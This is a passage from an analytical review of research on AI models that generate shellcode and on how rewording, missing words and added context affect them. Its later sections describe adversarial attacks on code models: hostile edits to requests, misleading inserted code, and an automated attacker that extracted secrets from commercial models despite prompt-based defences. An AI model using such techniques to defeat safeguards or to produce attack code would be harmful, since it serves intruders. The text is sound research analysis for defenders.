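Paul and colleagues did not apply the safeguards that Improta and colleagues used. Their method could change "character", in the sense of a letter or symbol, to "protagonist", and "Write a Java program" to "Publish a Java program". They allowed such substitutions on purpose, since users also choose words badly, but some of the resulting requests no longer had the same meaning. More importantly, they tested Llama 2, Codex, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Falcon, all from 2023 or earlier, so the study, though more recent, does not show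 whether newer models remain sensitive to wording.

Better evidence on that comes from outside code generation. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim et al., 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests and gave them to Claude Opus 4.5 and to GPT-5 at its minimum reasoning setting. For each type of change, it recorded the version that lowered scores the most. Typing errors, split words and similar faults lowered Claude's score by about 6.5 percentage points and GPT-5's by about 9.3. Paraphrases, which are closer to word substitution, lowered Claude's score by only 0.4 points but GPT-5's by 5.7. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that its standardised language may have made the questions easier.

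More reasoning may make models more robust. *TREAT* (2025) tested models on code that had been altered without changing what it does. GPT-5's average score did not change, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 6.5 percent and the older GPT-4o's by 20.7 percent. However, these tests changed the code rather than the wording of a request.

Newer models therefore seem less sensitive to honest rewording, though not immune to it. None of these studies measured the effect on attack code. A stronger base model also might not solve the problem for a specialised generator. Improta and colleagues blame their models' fragility on training descriptions that follow particular writing styles and are often too literal. A general model has seen many more ways of phrasing a request, but fine-tuning it on one team's descriptions could make it dependent on that team's style.

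## Experiments that retrain the models on varied wording

If a model fails on "deducting" because its training descriptions nearly always used "subtract", more varied training descriptions should help. Researchers call this data augmentation: adding altered examples to the training data or swapping them in for the originals. Improta and colleagues tried it in the study that measured how much accuracy the three models lose when the wording changes. Retraining restored most of the accuracy that CodeBERT and CodeT5+ had lost to synonyms, but less than half of what any model had lost to missing words.

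### How the training data changed

The researchers split the 5,900 pairs at random, using 80 percent for training, 10 percent to check progress during training and 10 percent for the final test. They altered 0, 25, 50 or 100 percent of the training descriptions and left the code unchanged. For example, "clear the contents of the EAX register" might become "empty the contents of the EAX register", paired with the same `xor eax, eax`. They retrained each model separately for substitution and for omission, and altered every description in the test set in the same way.

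The researchers replaced original descriptions with altered ones, so the training set always held about 4,720 pairs. If they had added altered copies instead, a better score could have come from either more variety or more examples. They also cite research on text classification in which extra data improved performance by less than half a percentage point once the training set had about 5,000 examples, though that may not hold for generating assembly.

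Substitution made the wording more varied because the software could choose different synonyms for the same word in different descriptions. The number of distinct words in the training set rose from 2,536 with no descriptions altered to 3,094 with all altered.

### How much of the lost accuracy returned

The table gives the results on the altered test descriptions. Each cell lists semantic accuracy first and robust accuracy second, both in percent.

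| Model | Change | 0% of training altered | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | Substitution | 51 / 66 | 52 / 80 | 57 / 85 | 57 / 87 |
| CodeBERT | Substitution | 49 / 68 | 62 / 86 | 66 / 90 | 64 / 88 |
| CodeT5+ | Substitution | 42 / 58 | 63 / 88 | 62 / 87 | 67 / 92 |
| Seq2Seq | Omission | 33 / 45 | 38 / 57 | 39 / 61 | 40 / 60 |
| CodeBERT | Omission | 32 / 44 | 45 / 61 | 46 / 63 | 48 / 66 |
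| CodeT5+ | Omission | 37 / 51 | 46 / 62 | 47 / 64 | 47 / 63 |

Improta and colleagues conclude that at least half of the training descriptions should be altered, but the two pre-trained models got most of the benefit from altering a quarter. CodeT5+ gained 21 points under substitution with a quarter altered, and only four more when all the descriptions were altered. Seq2Seq needed more altered examples before its semantic accuracy improved. It was the most accurate of the three under substitution before retraining and the least accurate afterwards, by a wide margin. Pre-training seems to help a model with synonyms only after the model has been fine-tuned on some varied wording.

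To see how much of the damage retraining repaired, compare the points regained with the points lost:

$$\text{share regained} = \frac{S_{\text{retrained}} - S_{\text{before}}}{S_{\text{original}} - S_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $S_{\text{original}}$ is a model's semantic accuracy on the original descriptions without any augmentation, $S_{\text{before}}$ is its accuracy on the altered descriptions before retraining, and $S_{\text{retrained}}$ is its best accuracy on them after retraining. CodeT5+'s accuracy fell from 69 to 42 percent under substitution and rose to 67 percent after retraining, recovering 25 of the 27 points lost.

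| Model | Change | Points lost | Points regained | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | Substitution | 14 | 6 | 43% |
| CodeBERT | Substitution | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| CodeT5+ | Substitution | 27 | 25 | 93% |
| Seq2Seq | Omission | 32 | 7 | 22% |
| CodeBERT | Omission | 37 | 16 | 43% |
| CodeT5+ | Omission | 32 | 10 | 31% |

Taking the best of three results makes the method look slightly better than it is. CodeBERT's share under substitution would be 75 percent instead of 85 if every model were trained on the fully altered set.

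Robust accuracy gives less extreme results because it ignores lucky new successes. CodeT5+ lost 42 percent of its earlier successes to substitution before retraining and 8 percent afterwards, so retraining removed about four fifths of the loss. The same calculation gives 69 percent for CodeBERT and 62 percent for Seq2Seq. For omission, the shares range from 27 to 39 percent. On either measure, then, retraining helped more with substitution than with omission.

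### Why missing words are harder to repair

A synonym gives the model the information it needs, but in a form it has not learned. Once training has paired "empty" with the same code as "clear", the model can treat the two words alike. In one example that Improta and colleagues picked out, the model had answered "deducting the contents of al" with `or al, bl`. After retraining, it produced the correct `sub bl, al`.

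Retraining can also help with some omissions. The words "0x4 into the BL register" almost always describe copying a value, so a model can learn to supply the missing verb. But it can't learn which register a user meant when nothing in the description points to one. Suppose ten test descriptions all read "zero out the register" once the names are gone, and five of them originally named EAX, three EBX and two ECX. A model that sees only the shortened sentence can get at most five right, and only by answering EAX every time. More generally, if $e'$ is the shortened description and $a$ ranges over the possible answers, with equivalent snippets counted as one, the highest accuracy any model can expect is

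$$\mathbb{E}_{e'}\left[\max_a \, p(a \mid e')\right]$$

No amount of retraining raises this ceiling, though the combined figure for omissions doesn't show how close the models came to it.

The way the researchers prepared the data probably made missing names even harder to handle. Their software replaced many names and values in the descriptions with numbered placeholders such as "var0", then put the originals back into the finished code. If a description leaves out the name, the software has nothing to put back, which would explain why the models answered "Negate it" with `not var`.

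Retraining on shortened descriptions made the models more accurate, but it also led to more wrong answers that were valid assembly, which an assembler would not catch. Before retraining, 67 percent of CodeBERT's answers to these descriptions were valid and 32 percent were correct, so about 35 percent were valid but wrong. After retraining on fully altered data, 94 percent were valid and 48 percent were correct, so about 46 percent were valid but wrong. The share of valid but wrong answers also rose from 38 to 43 percent for CodeT5+ and from 48 to 52 percent for Seq2Seq.

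Improta and colleagues explain the benefit of augmentation by showing that it makes the training and test descriptions more alike. They use the same measure of distance as before retraining, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their average $M$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

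Here $P(w)$ and $Q(w)$ are the frequencies of a word $w$ in the two sets. A word adds nothing to the total if it is equally common in both sets, and adds the most if it appears in only one.

| Test descriptions | Distance from original training data | Distance from half-altered training data |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.29 | – |
| Words substituted | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Verbs omitted | 0.38 | 0.34 |
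| Structural words omitted | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Names omitted | 0.36 | 0.32 |

These distances fit the explanation for synonyms, but similarity again accounts for only part of the result. Relative to a normal distance of 0.29, altering half of the training data removed 64 percent of the excess distance for substitution and between 43 and 57 percent for the omissions. If only similarity mattered, accuracy should have recovered by comparable percentages, but CodeT5+ trained on the same data regained 74 percent of its lost semantic accuracy under substitution and only 31 percent under omission.

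### The effect on unaltered descriptions

To check whether training on varied wording made the models worse at ordinary requests, the researchers took models trained on half-altered data and tested them on the original descriptions. Training with substitution raised semantic accuracy by 4.6 points for Seq2Seq and 3.1 for CodeT5+. Training with omission raised it by 4.0 points for CodeT5+ but lowered it by up to about 2 points for the other two models.

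One description specified moving the bits of AX to the right by the number in CL. The model trained on the original data generated `mov ax, cl`, apparently because "move" usually means copying a value. That instruction is invalid because AX holds 16 bits and CL holds eight. The model trained with omissions generated `shr ax, cl`, which shifts the bits correctly. Improta and colleagues suggest that training on descriptions with missing words led the model to give more weight to other words, such as "right".

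The largest gain is about 27 of the 590 test items, and the largest loss is about 12. Without repeated training runs, some of these differences could be due to chance. The results are stronger evidence that augmentation does little harm to performance on ordinary requests than that it improves performance.

The recovery figures compare a retrained model with the original one, so they don't show how much accuracy the retrained model still loses when the wording changes. After retraining with half of the training descriptions altered by substitution, CodeT5+ got about 72 percent of the original test descriptions right and 62 percent of the altered ones. That gap of 10 points was down from 27 before retraining. For Seq2Seq the gap hardly narrowed, from 14 points to about 13, because its accuracy rose on both sets.

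### Familiar changes and deliberate attacks

The single random split and the small models also limit these results. Using more splits would have multiplied the work of the three judges, who already had to check the results of 21 tests for each model. CodeT5+ had 220 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), whereas many current models have billions.

A more important limit is that the same software changed the wording in both the training and test data. It drew synonyms from the same word vectors and replaced about the same share of words in each description. A model could do well on this test by learning that "empty" can mean "clear", without getting any better at understanding "wipe". The researchers also did not test a model trained on synonyms on descriptions with missing words, or combine the two kinds of change in one description. Improta and colleagues acknowledge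 in their 2026 paper that artificial changes may not capture how differently people write.

Retraining also leaves many errors for an adversary to find, since even the best model in these experiments got a third of the descriptions wrong when they were altered by substitution.

*XOXO* (2025) tested retraining as a defence for models, including CodeBERT and CodeT5+, that classified code as defective or sound instead of generating it. The researchers attacked each model's training examples, added the altered programs to the training data, retrained the model and attacked it again. Even in the best case, with CodeT5+, the attack became only about 10 percentage points less effective, although it also became about 2.5 times less efficient. A survey of code models, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), similarly warns that training on disguised malicious code may not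 prepare a model for new kinds of disguise.

### Robust training of general code models

Later studies of ordinary programming tasks give a better idea of whether the method carries over to larger models. In the closest, *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five code models with one to seven billion parameters, one of them in two numerical formats. The training data consisted of about 30,000 programming requests, to which they added typing errors, word changes and rephrased sentences. The table gives the average share of Python tasks that the models solved at the first attempt.

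| Fine-tuning | Original wording | Altered wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1% | 6.2% |
| On original requests | 30.9% | 26.3% |
| On altered requests | 29.9% | 26.8% |

Fine-tuning of any kind produced nearly all of the improvement on altered wording. Using altered requests for it added only half a point and lowered the score on the original wording by one point. Improta and colleagues' result doesn't have this weakness, because they had already fine-tuned their comparison models on the original descriptions. Still, the effect was much smaller in general code models, which suggests that the large gains for attack code may be partly due to how narrow the original training descriptions were.

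Liu and colleagues report a clearer benefit because they measure robustness by relative degradation, the share of its score that a model loses when the wording changes. This share fell from 12.8 to 8.2 percent. But it can also fall when a model gets worse at the original tasks. One small model fine-tuned on the original wording solved 21.3 percent of the original tasks and 18.4 percent of the altered ones, a relative loss of 13.6 percent. The version fine-tuned on changed words solved fewer of both, 17.1 and 16.5 percent. Its relative loss was smaller, at 3.5 percent, only because its score on the original wording was lower.

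Fine-tuning the same model on typing errors cut the relative loss caused by typing errors from 33 to 13 percent. It did not help with changed words, which still caused a loss of about 15 percent, slightly worse than after fine-tuning on the original wording. Across the models, rephrasing whole sentences in the training data brought no statistically significant gain in robustness.

Liu and colleagues also varied the share of altered requests and the size of the training set. Altering 50 to 70 percent of the requests gave the best balance between robustness and ordinary accuracy, which broadly matches Improta and colleagues' advice. Doubling the training set made most of the models more robust, but tripling it brought little further benefit. Cutting it to half or a quarter made all of them less accurate and less robust. Even a quarter of this dataset is larger than the attack-code dataset,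 which has 4,720 pairs, so adding altered examples to the attack-code dataset instead of replacing the originals might have produced larger gains.

*Improving Code LLM Robustness to Prompt Perturbations via Layer-Aware Model Editing* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to make models more robust by changing just one layer, rather than retraining them on a large altered dataset. The researchers used a single request and an altered version of it. To choose the layer, they copied the model's internal values for the original request into its processing of the altered one, layer by layer, and checked where this did most to restore correct code. They then adjusted that layer so that the two requests produced similar values. On other requests with the same kind of change, the edit regained about 30 percent of the lost accuracy on average, but only 16 percent when the change was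 a rephrased sentence. Accuracy on unaltered requests barely changed.

In *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 32 billion parameters without any correct answers to learn from. The model first tries to clean up a badly worded request and writes many programs for the cleaned version. Software groups the programs by structure and takes one from the largest group as the target. The model then practises on the original request and earns a higher reward the more closely its code resembles the target. It therefore learns a mistake if most of its programs share it.

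Retraining on varied wording raised the share of tasks solved by an average of 3.0 to 4.0 percentage points, depending on the model. The gains were smaller on kinds of rewording that a model had not been trained on. On tasks with changed words, a model trained on changed words gained 4.8 points, while one trained on rephrased paragraphs gained 1.8 points, or about three tasks out of 164.

Yang and colleagues note that requests with missing or contradictory requirements may need a different solution, such as asking the user for clarification. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trains a model to do this. The researchers removed some of the information from reports of software problems and turned the gaps into questions. They used 3,000 of these examples to teach an eight-billion-parameter model to ask about what was missing. At first the model often asked for details already in the report or asked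 stock questions, so the researchers added a second stage of training that rewarded more relevant questions. An attack-code generator trained this way could respond to "zero out the register" by asking which register the user meant.

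## Experiments that add the preceding instructions

A generator can infer which register the user meant if the previous instruction named it. In *Reading between the Lines* (2026), Improta and colleagues return to the two-step request about the byte in ESI that had produced `not var`, but change the second step to "Negate the result".

The study extends a conference paper by Liguori, Improta and colleagues (2024), *Enhancing AI-based Generation of Software Exploits with Contextual Information*, which used the same example but gave `not esi` as the correct answer. The 2026 paper gives `not byte [esi]`, which changes the byte instead of its address. So the researchers did not settle on one reading, even when they could see the previous line.

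Both papers test the simple remedy of putting the earlier descriptions in front of the current one. They also test whether models can ignore an earlier description that is irrelevant to the current one.

### How the researchers supplied the context

The dataset has 2,167 pairs of descriptions and code, drawn from 20 shellcodes and the 510 multi-line snippets in Shellcode_IA32. In their earlier study of reworded descriptions, Improta and colleagues used software to delete words. For this dataset, three assembly experts wrote the descriptions and deliberately left some of them vague.

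| Earlier descriptions supplied | Pairs | Example, with the current description last | Expected code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 963 | "Increment the value in the register" | `inc eax` |
| One related | 360 | "Clear the eax register"; "Move 22 into the lower byte" | `mov al, 22` |
| Two related | 238 | "Move eax to edx"; "Right shift the register by byte 16"; "Add the result to eax" | `add eax, edx` |
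| One or two unrelated | 303 each | "Increment edi"; "Add 3 to al"; "Jump short to switch" | `jmp short switch` |

The unrelated descriptions come from the same shellcode as the current instruction and often appear near it, but the current instruction doesn't depend on them.

Six of the nine models were small and fine-tuned. CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and PLBart are encoder-decoder models, which first process the whole request, relating each word to those before and after it, and then generate the answer. CodeGen, CodeGPT and CodeParrot are decoder-only models, which process the request and the answer as one continuous text, relating each word only to earlier ones. The researchers joined the descriptions with a special marker and fine-tuned the models on the joined text, with a separate training set for each condition.

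The other three, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and StableCode, were instruction-tuned models that received the same joined descriptions in a prompt. The prompt described the model as an expert in assembly, explained the marker and instructed the model to translate only the last description. A second version added four worked examples, which the researchers drew at random from the training data for that condition and reused for every test item. They removed explanations and formatting from the models' answers, partly by hand.

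### What one earlier description changed

The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference. The figures for the instruction-tuned models are for prompts without worked examples.

| Model | No context | One related | Two related | One unrelated | Two unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 46.0 | 61.1 | 47.9 | 30.2 | 35.7 |
| CodeT5+ | 59.4 | 62.4 | 62.8 | 45.4 | 47.3 |
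| PLBart | 7.4 | 13.6 | 10.3 | 17.0 | 7.3 |
| CodeGen | 30.9 | 43.7 | 36.3 | 61.8 | 50.8 |
| CodeGPT | 16.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 46.8 | 37.0 |
| CodeParrot | 21.8 | 27.7 | 21.0 | 54.4 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 39.7 | 41.0 | 40.5 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 32.1 | 30.7 | 34.9 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| StableCode | 10.9 | 12.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 | 0.4 |

All six fine-tuned models scored higher with one related description than with none, gaining 8.6 points on average. CodeBERT gained the most, at 15 points. CodeT5+, which had the highest score without context, gained only three. The instruction-tuned models' scores hardly changed.

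With an unrelated description, CodeBERT and CodeT5+ lost about 16 and 14 points. The three decoder-only models improved by more than they had with a related description, and CodeGen doubled its score. The instruction-tuned models almost stopped producing exact matches.

Both papers' summaries obscure this split. Liguori and colleagues list as a main finding that unnecessary information did not degrade performance. Average exact match across their six models did rise, from 30.3 to 42.6 percent, but the large gains of the decoder-only models hide the losses of the two models that had been best without context. The introduction to the 2026 paper repeats that unrelated information does not degrade fine-tuned models, but its tables show the harm to CodeBERT and CodeT5+, and its later discussion calls that harm significant.

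Improta and colleagues also checked the outputs with ACCA, the symbolic-execution tool. CodeBERT's semantic accuracy was 45.8 percent without context, 61.9 percent with one related description and 29.8 percent with one unrelated description. CodeGen scored 31.0, 44.2 and 58.2 percent in the same three conditions. DeepSeek-Coder scored between 40 and 42 percent without context and with related context, but only 7.6 percent with one unrelated description. These scores are so close to the exact-match scores that they add little independent confirmation.

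More than 95 percent of CodeGen's answers were syntactically valid assembly in every condition, but without context only 31 percent were correct. So nearly two thirds of its answers to standalone descriptions would have assembled but were wrong.

A working tool would not know in advance whether the previous line mattered. Improta and colleagues suggest that such a tool could keep a sliding window of earlier instructions and always supply them. Whether that pays depends on how often the earlier line is relevant. If a relevant line adds $G$ points to a model's accuracy and an irrelevant one costs $L$ points, always including the previous line helps only when the share of relevant lines, $p$, satisfies

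$$p > \frac{L}{G + L}$$

By exact-match scores, adding the previous lines would help CodeBERT if slightly more than half of them were relevant, whereas CodeT5+ would need about 82 percent to be relevant. These thresholds are rough because the model that gained and the model that lost were trained on different data.

### Whether a second earlier description helps

Five of the six fine-tuned models did worse with two related descriptions than with one, and CodeT5+ scored about the same. Improta and colleagues explain that shellcode is compact and that an instruction rarely depends on more than one or two before it, so the extra text mostly dilutes the useful part. They had trouble finding enough examples in which two earlier lines mattered.

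Some requests need both preceding lines. In the example that ends with "Add the result to eax", only the first description names EDX. The paper's sample prompt with worked examples includes the second and third descriptions but not the first, so nothing in it identifies the register.

The fine-tuned models were also trained on fewer of the longer inputs. Their training data included 180 examples with one related description but only 81 with two, which may explain part of the decline.

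The instruction-tuned models showed the opposite pattern when they received four worked examples. Qwen2.5-Coder scored 32.1 percent without context, 23.7 percent with one related description, and 41.0 percent with two. The other two models also did better with two than with one. This conflicts with the paper's statement that returns diminished "in all cases" after the first description. But the worked examples differed between conditions, so an unlucky selection could have lowered the scores with one description. In one of the examples the paper prints, the answer uses ESI although neither description mentions it.

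### Whether the conditions are comparable

The cleanest test would give one model the same current descriptions with no context, with related context and with unrelated context. According to the paper's account of its data, the researchers ran a different test. In the table below, "alone" means a description with no context.

| Condition | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 770 alone | 96 alone |
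| One related | 867 alone, 180 related | 48 alone, 90 related |
| Two related | 867 alone, 81 related | 48 alone, 79 related |
| One unrelated | 867 alone, 324 related, 103 unrelated | 48 alone, 18 related, 100 unrelated |
| Two unrelated | 867 alone, 214 related, 103 unrelated | 48 alone, 12 related, 100 unrelated |

Training for the condition with one unrelated description used about two thirds more pairs than training without context. It also included more related examples than training for the condition meant to measure the effect of related context. Some of CodeGen's improvement could therefore come from the additional training.

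The test descriptions may also have differed in difficulty. The researchers made many of the standalone descriptions vague. For example, "Increment the value in the register" can't be answered without guessing the register. An instruction that doesn't depend on the previous line is more likely to have a complete description, such as "Jump short to switch". A model could therefore score higher in the unrelated condition because its descriptions were easier, even if the extra text didn't help.

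Improta and colleagues defend the unequal sizes by arguing that they reflect how often each kind of sequence occurs in real shellcode. They also point out that every model faced the same conditions. That makes it fair to compare models within a condition, but it doesn't isolate the effect of context on any one model.

The reported scores also don't fit the stated test sets. StableCode's lowest score was 0.38 percent, but a single correct answer out of 160 would be 0.63 percent. DeepSeek-Coder's overall score of 5.7 percent is just as hard to reconcile with the table. It had no training that could differ between conditions, and it got about 40 percent right both without context and with related context. At that rate, the 66 test pairs that had no unrelated text would give it about 16 percent overall, even if it failed every other item.

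Every exact-match score in the table corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 524. The 20 shellcodes have 528 lines in total, so the researchers may have tested nearly all of those lines in every condition. That would make the comparison fairer than the paper's description suggests, but the paper doesn't describe such a test, and some of the same lines might then also have been in the training data.

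If the test sets did contain 524 items, chance alone could easily produce a difference of three or four points between conditions. The gain for CodeT5+ with one related description and all the changes for DeepSeek-Coder with related context fall within that range. The gains for CodeBERT and CodeGen are much larger, but their cause is still uncertain because of the differences in training.

### Why unrelated text may help one model and harm another

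Improta and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models process text. They suggest that an encoder blends the irrelevant description into its representation of the whole request. They think a decoder-only model can give the irrelevant words little weight and concentrate on the current description, but that a related description might divide its attention. They did not measure how much weight any model gave to each part of the input.

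Two of the paper's results count against this explanation. StableCode is also a decoder-only model, but it did far worse with unrelated text. It had not been fine-tuned, so the benefit may require fine-tuning, but a decoder-only architecture can't be enough to produce it. PLBart is an encoder-decoder model, yet its score rose from 7.4 to 17.0 percent with one unrelated description. The paper attributes this to PLBart's decoder, which writes from left to right, but the decoders of CodeBERT and CodeT5+ also write from left to right, and those models lost accuracy.

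More training doesn't fully explain the result either, because CodeBERT and CodeT5+ received the same extra examples as CodeGen. The extra training may have helped the decoder-only models more because they started from much lower scores, but the experiment can't separate that effect from any benefit of the unrelated text.

The instruction-tuned models' failure seems less severe when measured by METEOR, which scores the words an answer shares with the reference and penalizes missing words much more than extra ones. When DeepSeek-Coder received one unrelated description, its exact-match rate fell from 39.7 to 5.7 percent, but its METEOR score fell only from 61.5 to 52.1. Qwen2.5-Coder showed almost the same pattern.

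One possible explanation, which the paper doesn't consider, is that these models answered every description and not only the last. Suppose the input is "Increment EDI" followed by "Clear EAX", and the reference is `xor eax, eax`. A model that writes `inc edi` and then `xor eax, eax` has included the correct instruction but scores zero on exact match. METEOR combines precision $P$, the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, with recall $R$, the share of the reference's words that are in the answer:

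$$F = \frac{10PR}{R + 9P}$$

Counting the comma as a word, four of the six words in the answer match, so $P = 4/6$. All four reference words are present, so $R = 1$. This gives a METEOR score of about 0.95, which the small deduction for broken word order barely changes. Edit distance penalises the extra line and would give a similarity of only about 0.6.

The scores with two unrelated descriptions fit this explanation. DeepSeek-Coder's edit-distance score fell further, from 36.4 to 26.5, as it would if the answer had become longer, while its METEOR score stayed almost unchanged at 51.7. With one unrelated description, adding four worked examples that answered only the last description raised Qwen2.5-Coder's exact matches from 5.3 to 17.4 percent. All three models had more exact matches with the examples than without them when unrelated text was present, although the paper concludes that worked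 examples do not reduce the harm from such text.

This remains an inference, and one result is hard to reconcile with it. If a model answered every description, it should also have failed when the earlier description was related, but DeepSeek-Coder's exact match did not fall in that case. The models' syntactic accuracy also declined with unrelated text, so at least some of the outputs contained other errors. Checking the actual answers would show whether the inference is correct.

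If a model merely repeats earlier steps, a clearer prompt or a script that keeps only the last instruction might fix most of the failures. Uncorrected repetition could still break the generated code, because running `inc edi` twice adds two to EDI instead of one.

### Fine-tuned and instruction-tuned models

In the 2026 paper, the fine-tuned model CodeT5+ beat all three instruction-tuned models in every condition, though one of them, Qwen2.5-Coder, has more than 30 times as many parameters. But without context, the instruction-tuned DeepSeek-Coder beat four of the six fine-tuned models, so the results don't support the paper's conclusion that instruction-tuned models consistently do worse than fine-tuned ones.

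The comparison also favours models trained on the dataset. The expected answer to "Increment the value in the register" is `inc eax`, and a fine-tuned model can learn from other examples that "the register" usually means EAX. A general model can understand the English and still choose another register. It might also clear a register with `mov eax, 0` where the dataset has `xor eax, eax`, and both exact match and ACCA would count that as wrong. The fine-tuned models' advantage therefore comes partly from learning one dataset's conventions. This is useful to a tester who follows the same conventions, but it makes the advantage weaker evidence that fine-tuned models are better at working out what a user means.

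General models can also acquire this familiarity. In *RedShell*, Bessa, Trindade and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder, which had done poorly from prompts alone, on the PowerShell dataset from *The Power of Words*. It scored higher than the earlier fine-tuned versions of CodeGPT, CodeGen and CodeT5+ on every measure of textual similarity, even though two of those had first been trained further on ordinary PowerShell. The test used a different language and no added context, but it suggests that the lack of fine-tuning was a major reason for Qwen2.5-Coder's low scores on assembly.

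All nine models are small by current standards, with at most seven billion parameters. The instruction-tuned ones ran with each parameter compressed to four bits. Improta and colleagues left out larger models partly because DeepSeek-Coder's 33-billion-parameter version scored only about 3 percent better than its 6.7-billion-parameter version on a general programming benchmark. That result is weak evidence of how well a larger model would cope with vague requests or irrelevant text. *When Prompts Go Wrong* found that larger models were generally more robust to unclear descriptions of ordinary programming tasks, although smaller models often did as well or better on one of its benchmarks.

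The researchers also excluded ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, whose operators prohibit malicious uses and whose models often refuse such requests. Liguori and colleagues add that attackers and defenders both have reason not to reveal their techniques to an outside service. The experiments therefore represent someone who builds a private generator with modest hardware and provide no evidence about the leading commercial models.

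Results from newer models make it doubtful that a line or two of irrelevant text would still cause such a collapse. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-120b, which reason at length before answering, on 1,055 ordinary programming problems. Adding a lot of extra input lowered Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy by only two points, to 85 percent, and gpt-oss-120b's by one point, to 88 percent. Both models did worse when the prompt contained two tasks. Qwen3.5-27B solved 78 percent of the problems in each position, while gpt-oss-120b solved 86 percent of the second tasks but only 51 percent of the first.

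## Inputs written to make a generator fail or misbehave

The unrelated lines in those experiments were ordinary instructions that happened to come first. An adversary chooses the text that does the most damage. Some adversaries want to spoil one user's code, while others want a model to write insecure code for everyone who uses it. Defenders can also write hostile text to derail an AI agent that is breaking into their systems. Nearly all the experiments on these threats used general code models or agents, so their results apply to attack-code generators mainly by analogy.

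### Altered requests that spoil the code

An adversary who wants to alter a request has to reach it before the model does. In *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025) consider an intruder on the model's server, or a malicious employee, who edits requests and sees only the model's answers. They sort the edits by size. Character edits include typing errors and swapped letters, word edits include synonyms, and sentence edits include changing the tense or translating the text into another language and back.

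One study applied 34 kinds of edit to two standard sets of Python tasks, HumanEval (164 tasks) and MBPP (974), and tested six models with at most eight billion parameters each. Its main conclusion is that word edits do the most harm and sentence edits the least, because a rewritten sentence still leaves the model enough context to recover the meaning.

That ranking may not be reliable. For one model, CodeGen-2B-mono, word edits to the description lowered the HumanEval score by a median of 24 percent, character edits by 12 percent and sentence edits by 5 percent. But the percentages imply that the researchers used a starting score of about 41 percent for three of the six word edits and 25 percent for the other three. The model solved between 21 and 25 percent of the tasks after each of the six word edits. Measured from 25 percent throughout, the median loss would be about 8 percent for word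 edits and 10 percent for character edits. Two other models' HumanEval results have the same problem.

Comparing the edits by origin is more informative. Most edits followed fixed rules that imitate ordinary variation. Six came from attack programs, which look for the words or letters that most affect a language model's output. The table shows the share of tasks that Llama 3, the strongest model in the study, solved after edits to the description.

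| Edit to the description | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 60% |
| Ordinary character edits | 48–58% | 57–60% |
| Ordinary word edits | 48–52% | 55–60% |
| Translation and back, or change of tense | 49–57% | 60–61% |
| Attack programs | 56–58% | 33–36% |

On MBPP, the attack programs lowered the model's score by over 40 percent, while ordinary edits lowered it by less than 10 percent. On HumanEval, the attack programs barely lowered it, and ordinary synonyms did more harm. Deliberately chosen changes can do much more damage than ordinary variation, but these programs did not reliably find damaging ones.

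Liu and colleagues checked 381 altered tasks by hand and found that the attack programs sometimes damaged a task's meaning, so some of the failures may not reflect a weakness in the model. But the programs prepared their edits in advance, and an adversary who kept trying new edits against one particular model could cause more failures.

### Defences written into the prompt

People who use a commercial model usually can't retrain it, but they can add warnings or examples to the prompt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*, tested this on a simpler task than writing code, in which the models had to pick one word to summarise a Python function.

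The researchers edited the functions without changing what they do, for example by renaming variables or adding lines that never run. They worked out the most damaging edits on a small model whose internal calculations they could inspect, then gave the same edited functions to larger models. The small model got 45 percent of the edited functions wrong. GPT-4 failed on 21 percent of those it had previously got right, Claude 2 on 23 percent and GPT-3.5 on 29 percent. An adversary can therefore use a freely available model to develop an attack on a model they cannot inspect.

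In a second attack, GPT-4 itself wrote print statements to fit a misleading description of each function, and the researchers inserted up to five of these statements. The table shows the share of GPT-4's earlier successes that turned into errors under each attack.

| Defence added to the prompt | Edits from the small model | Five misleading print statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 21.9% |
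| Examples of edited functions with correct answers | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| Researchers' instruction to undo the edits | 16.6% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4's own instruction, based on examples | 4.3% | 17.9% |
| GPT-4's own instruction, based on the known kinds of edit | 3.9% | 22.2% |

The last defence worked best against the first attack. With it, GPT-4 failed on about 5 percent of functions, edited or not, so the edits no longer made a visible difference. The same defence was useless against five misleading print statements. Prompts of this kind work when the defender knows what the adversary will do, and Zhang and colleagues state that they assume this knowledge.

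That study used a 2023 version of GPT-4, but newer models still have the problem. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI attacker that tried to extract secrets from other models and revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. In more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence set-ups, it eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed their secrets under default safety settings. Only a filter in ordinary software, which checked each answer before the user received it, prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks.

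A code generator is harder to protect in this way. A filter can search for a known secret, but to reject `xor ebx, ebx` as an answer to "clear EAX" it would need a way to determine what the correct code does. ACCA can make this check only because it is given a reference answer, which users who need the generator don't have.

### Poisoned training data

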